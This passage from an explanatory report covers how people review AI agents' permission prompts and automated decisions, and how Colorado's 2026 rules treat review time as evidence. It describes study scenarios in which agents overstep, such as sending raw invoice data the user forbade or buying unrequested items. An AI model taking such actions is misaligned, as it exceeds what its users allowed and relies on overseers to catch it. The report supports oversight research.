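| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulated reviewer does better with fewer prompts because routine ones use up attention. But the test had no human reviewers, and the result follows from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at best.

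With Anthropic's rates, cutting prompts would achieve less. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the last 50, for an average of 1.1 caught. A filter that removed 50 safe prompts would raise that to 1.7. If the filter also let four dangerous commands run without a prompt, the user would catch about 1.0 of the remaining six. Cutting prompts helps only if dangerous commands seldom run without one, and even with a perfect filter this user would approve more than eight of the ten.

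### What the response times would have added

Anthropic published no response times, although they could have helped explain why 910 people approved a dangerous command. Some may have clicked without reading, while others may have read the command and decided it couldn't matter in a test environment. Only the second explanation depends on the artificial setting, so the two have different implications for real work.

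As with other seeded items, the response time on the planted prompt would be best compared with the time on a matching harmless one, here an ordinary prompt of similar length that the same tester approved just before. Equally short times would suggest that the tester read neither prompt, while a longer time on the planted prompt would suggest that the tester noticed something odd but approved it anyway.

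If response times vary as much as in the earlier baggage-screening example, 910 pairs would be enough to estimate the typical ratio between times for planted and ordinary commands to within about 6%. Researchers should still look at the full distribution of ratios, because the typical ratio could be near one even if a hundred people hesitated for a long time.

Response times from the 143 testers who blocked the command would also be useful. If none of them took less than 1.5 seconds, a tester who approved a similar command in 0.4 seconds probably didn't read it. Auditors could then try 1.5 seconds as a threshold in ordinary sessions, though it might be slightly high, since people may double-check before they block something.

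Response times would also help explain the decline during sessions. If testers became faster without catching less, as the students who saw many drug alerts did, they were probably getting used to the screen. Habituation would be a better explanation if the same people's times and catch rates fell together.

Timing would have to start when the prompt came into view, because programmers often do something else while an agent works. Otherwise the response times would include waiting, like the pull-request latency that Yu and colleagues measured.

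### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that recorded decision times. Each of the 80 volunteers approved or denied 12 actions that an AI agent proposed, and half of those actions broke the user's instructions.

Many of the violations could not be identified from the action alone. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data, which the user had said not to send.

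Each participant used one of four screens. The conventional screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

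| Screen | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more information took longer and caught more violations. The extra time alone probably wasn't the reason, because the short description didn't show where the contents of report.csv came from.

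Both rates rise down the table, so part of the improvement comes from people being more willing to reject. The criterion (c) falls from about 0.75 with the short description to 0.19 with the linked summary. But sensitivity (d′) also rises, from about 1.3 to 1.8, so people also got better at telling violations from legitimate actions. These figures are rough because they pool the answers of 20 people for each screen.

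The log and the linked summary make the most useful comparison because they contain the same facts. People with the summary were about five seconds faster, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. After adjustment, they also caught 8 percentage points more of the violations, but this could be chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The results give no evidence that the slower decisions were better.

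Even the people with the short description caught 45% of the violations, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the frequency of bad actions probably explains some of the gap. Hossain and colleagues' participants made only 12 decisions, and half the actions were violations. The researchers warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

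Results from a timed browser game fit this explanation. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 player decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% of the time they blocked a command that deletes old build files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

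### Approving more than the task required

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

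One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved at the prompt | Total time per person |
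|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 s |
| Model handled routine actions | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 120 s |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 129 s, including writing the rules |

Many of these approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Someone who approved everything unread would have approved both. The group also rejected only about 6% of the necessary actions. Users may be willing to allow some actions outside the assigned task, so Yan's approval rates don't measure how often people were careless.

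The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the prompt appeared. Their high approval rate is hard to interpret because the prompts they saw depended on those rules. Someone who had chosen "never" for private data never saw a prompt about it, so the rate didn't include the people most opposed to such actions. That may explain some of the difference from the other groups, but Yan couldn't establish the cause.

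These times are another example of how a throughput average can mislead. People who approved every action averaged 7.9 seconds per prompt, while those who shared the work with a model averaged 12. The second group may not have been more careful, because it had no routine prompts to bring its average down. Both groups could have spent the same time on the ten actions they had in common. If the first group spent 12 seconds on each of those and 2.8 seconds on each of the eight routine ones, its total would be the 142 seconds that Yan recorded.

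### What developers say they skip

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. To decide which respondents had paid attention, they fitted a two-group mixture model to the completion times from one recruitment channel, as test researchers do to find rapid guesses. They then dropped everyone from that channel who had finished in under 13 minutes. This removed 251 of 461 responses, possibly including some honest ones. After further checks, 203 remained.

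Of those, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues note that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

Careful review of code didn't reliably carry over to commands. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approve some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and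 how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how freely they approve actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. If everyone who said they read carefully caught clearly dangerous commands, a similar group would catch at least 48% of them, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The testers may have been less careful than these practitioners, or the practitioners may overestimate how carefully they read.

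Most of the practitioners (77%) also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible when there are hundreds of prompts, but it works only if they can recognise the risky ones at a glance. Checking afterwards could catch some of what they miss, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

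## Colorado's 2026 rules: review time as legal evidence

Many businesses in Colorado may soon need records of how people review automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a state law taking effect on 1 January 2027 covers automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare, insurance and essential government services. On 19 November 2026, Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules for applying the law. If the person making such a decision sees an AI score first, the rules presume that the score influenced the result. A business can challenge that presumption, partly by showing that the person had enough time to review other information.

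### How the presumption works

The law applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the statute's definition, which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and to affect the outcome. Both are hard for an outsider to prove because only the recruiter or loan officer knows how much the score mattered, so the presumption makes the business produce the evidence.

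Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted Rule 6.2. The presumption applies if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the business reviews it before or during the decision. The business can then offer several kinds of evidence in response. The records in the right-hand column are suggestions, not part of the rules.

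| Evidence against the presumption | Records that could support it |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output | Files opened, interview notes |
| The decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for that review | Caseload and working hours |
| The decision-maker had the authority to conduct their own review | Written policy, earlier decisions that went against the tool |
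| The decision-maker had expertise in the subject | Training and experience |
| The decision departed from the output | The output and the decision, side by side |

The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, so a business that can't rebut it hasn't necessarily discriminated or done anything else wrong. A covered employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, which must be done without AI assistance. These deadlines limit how long the candidate waits, but a review that ends on day 44 could have taken the reviewer five hours or five minutes.

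### The hiring manager who saw the score

In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. According to Staney, the manager can probably rebut it if there is evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has nothing to rebut it with.

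Response time could mislead in either direction. Suppose a manager spends 10 minutes on each of 12 candidates' work samples and 30 minutes interviewing each candidate. That is eight hours of review, most of it away from the hiring software. The manager might then open the ranked list and pick a name in two seconds. Another manager might leave the list open for twenty minutes, read only the names and scores, and pick the top one. Judging by the software's log, the second manager would look more careful. Interview notes and a calendar would be much better evidence of careful review than time on the final screen.

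Staney concludes that Colorado now treats a recruiter's speed as evidence. The quoted wording is narrower, because it concerns whether the decision-maker *had* the time reasonably necessary, and a person can have enough time without using it. The most relevant figure is therefore the caseload, which the employer controls.

Suppose a recruiter must decide on 240 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. If reading an application properly takes at least five minutes, the recruiter could have read no more than 96 of them, or 40%. But some applications may not need a full reading. If 100 of the applicants lack a licence that the job requires, and the recruiter can see this in 10 seconds, rejecting them takes about 17 minutes and leaves time to read 92 of the other 140. The recruiter could then have decided 192 applications properly. The employer still didn't provide enough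 time, but the shortfall drops from 144 applications to 48.

As with Cigna's doctors, a heavy caseload can prove that some reviews didn't happen, but a light one can't prove that any did.

### What changed between August and November

In August the Department of Law was considering two versions of the test. Under Standard 1, an output was exempt from the law only if its effect on the decision was trivial. Under Standard 2, it could also be exempt if other information played a significantly larger role. Neither version mentioned time. By October the Department had chosen Standard 2, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

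Both August versions applied the presumption only when the decision was consistent with the output. Crenshaw objected that this penalises accuracy, since a trained reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would fall under the presumption every time. If a reviewer and a tool each get about 90% of yes-or-no decisions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 82% of decisions without either influencing the other, which supports the objection.

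The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't include that condition. Seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption, and a decision that departed from the score counts as evidence for the business. This answers the complaint about penalising agreement, but it also widens the presumption, because a manager who rejects the tool's top candidate now has to show that the score didn't matter. That is reasonable in some cases, because a manager can go against a ranking and still have interviewed only the ten people it put first.

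Standard 1 also listed evidence that would be especially useful, a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. This record proves that the person formed an opinion without the tool, but not that the final decision was independent. In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians gave up correct first answers when a faulty AI disagreed. An employer could avoid that problem by hiding the score until the decision is final. The presumption would then not arise under the quoted wording, unless the tool had already screened the candidates.

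The law may also leave a gap because it excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. A manager might read an AI summary of each application, look at the score and never open the application. The employer could argue that the summary counted as other information, although a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification makes an independent judgement impossible. Standard 1 would have directly addressed whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the Department in October, calls for records of what human reviewers considered, which would show whether anyone opened the application.

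### When enforcement begins

Businesses' duties start on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear when enforcement will begin. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, which the new one replaces. KPA, a workplace compliance company, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the earlier law on 27 April, but considers that the order no longer has an immediate practical effect because of the new law. Others treat the order as still in force. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as suspended, and Staney wrote on 3 December that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

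Even without the order, early penalties for a poorly documented review seem unlikely. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. During the rulemaking, the Department said it would concentrate on egregious and intentional violations while businesses adjusted, though Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement isn't binding later. The rules also apply beyond hiring. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that they expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, where reviewers may handle many more cases per day than a hiring manager does.

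### Time in California and Europe

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and use a similar test, but businesses can avoid them more easily because they apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Review time is not a condition, although a reviewer with ten seconds per case could hardly meet the second one.

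The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have serious effects on a person. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement doesn't avoid the restriction. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight adds that overseers need enough time.

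Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closest to naming a statistical warning sign of rubber-stamping. It warns in its AI guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they really assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone isn't enough to show rubber-stamping, because reviewers should agree with a tool 99% of the time if it is right 99% of the time.

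Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. The article sets no minimum review time. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

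### Why a fixed minimum works badly

"Reasonably necessary" is vague, and a fixed number would be easier to enforce. For example, a regulator could require at least 60 seconds per application, and the software could disable the reject button until that time has passed.

In the earlier example, this rule, which is meant to ensure careful reading, would require the recruiter to spend 100 minutes on the 100 applicants without a licence, up from 17. That would leave about 2 minutes 43 seconds for each of the other 140 applications, which do need careful reading, down from about 3 minutes 19 seconds.

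Recruiters can also easily meet the minimum time without reading. A recruiter could open ten applications in separate windows, wait a minute and reject all ten. Software can stop the timer when a window is hidden, but not when the recruiter looks at a phone. Fining people for answering too quickly did little to reduce misses in the visual search experiments, and a locked button gives reviewers even less reason to use the extra time.

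A minimum review time is more useful as a benchmark for auditors than as a software lock that blocks earlier decisions. An auditor can check whether the hours the employer paid for were enough for the cases it assigned, using minimum feasible times measured separately for simple and complicated cases. Reviewers can't change the result by waiting before they click, because it depends only on the caseload and the paid hours. If logs are also available, a large cluster of decisions just after a known minimum is suspicious, because real reading times vary with the length of the application.

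### Adding override rates and seeded errors

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that the reviewer rejects. It means little until someone has measured how often the tool is wrong, but the two figures together can put a limit on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ override rate / share of outputs that are wrong

If a tool is wrong in 8% of cases and the reviewer overrides it in 1%, the reviewer caught at most an eighth of its errors, even if every override was correct. The error rate will usually be an estimate from a sample. If independent experts found 16 errors in 200 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. The reviewer could then have caught at most 8% to 22% of the errors, which would be alarming even at the top of that range.

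An override rate that matches the error rate is much less informative. If a tool is wrong in 8% of cases, a reviewer who rejects 8% of its outputs at random would match the error rate but catch only 8% of the errors. Seeded errors can show whether the reviewer is overriding the faulty outputs. The invented reviewers below all use a tool with this 8% error rate.

| Median response time | Override rate | Seeded errors caught | Likely explanation |
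|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.5% | 1 of 20 | Approves nearly everything unread |
| 40 s | 1% | 2 of 20 | Waits before approving, or reads without noticing errors |
| 45 s | 8% | 2 of 20 | Overrides the tool in the wrong places |
| 6 s | 7% | 16 of 20 | Quick and effective |

An auditor who relied on response time alone would suspect the last reviewer and trust the two in the middle, while one who looked only at override rates would trust the third as much as the fourth. Twenty seeds give only a rough catch rate, but the gap between 2 and 16 catches is far too large to be due to chance.

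The method is harder to apply to hiring than to code or prescriptions, because experts often disagree about who should have got the job. It works best on errors of fact. An employer could take an old application from a candidate who clearly met the requirements, remove the name, and show it to a recruiter with a low score based on a misread employment date. A recruiter who checks the application should notice the error. Because the application is old, no current candidate loses a job if the recruiter misses it.

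Statistics on past reviews still can't settle a dispute about one candidate. A recruiter who catches 80% of seeded errors might have skipped the disputed application, and Rule 6.3 calls for evidence of the review that the manager says took place. A short note written at the time would help, especially if it mentions something from the interview or work sample that isn't in the AI output. Reviewers can also fake notes, just as doctors can pick a meaningless reason for overriding an alert, so an auditor should check a sample of notes against the files.

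### Objections to timing reviewers

One objection is that reviewers will learn to produce whatever the auditor measures. The mildest example is waiting before clicking. Colorado's rules may encourage a worse one, because a decision that departs from the output counts in the employer's favour. An employer could create this evidence by telling recruiters to reject a few recommendations each week. If the tool is right 92% of the time and recruiters choose at random, about 92% of those rejections will overturn correct recommendations and harm applicants. Catching seeded errors is harder to fake, since the surest way to do it is to look for errors. But a reviewer could also catch them by rejecting far more items than necessary, so the auditor has to track false rejections too.

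Monitoring can also be unfair to reviewers. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, says the industry has always tracked how fast recruiters work and never how they decide. Adding a minimum review time to an existing speed target would make their position worse. A recruiter who had to review 240 applications a day for at least five minutes each would need 20 hours. The recruiter would have to miss the quota or fake the reviews, and either would be logged as the recruiter's failure.

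An employer can reduce that burden by checking caseloads before timing reviewers, and by pooling response times and seeded results across a team. Pooling protects individuals, but it makes a careless reviewer harder to find.

Crenshaw raises a different concern, that presuming influence removes the incentive to have people review decisions. An employer might find it cheaper to accept that the law covers its tool, send the required explanations and let the software decide. Being able to rebut the presumption gives employers some reason to keep a real review, but only if proving the review was real costs less than complying. Most hiring already produces interview notes and work samples, so proof should add little expense there. A debt collector whose staff approve hundreds of automated decisions a day has no such records, and creating them would mean giving the staff fewer cases.
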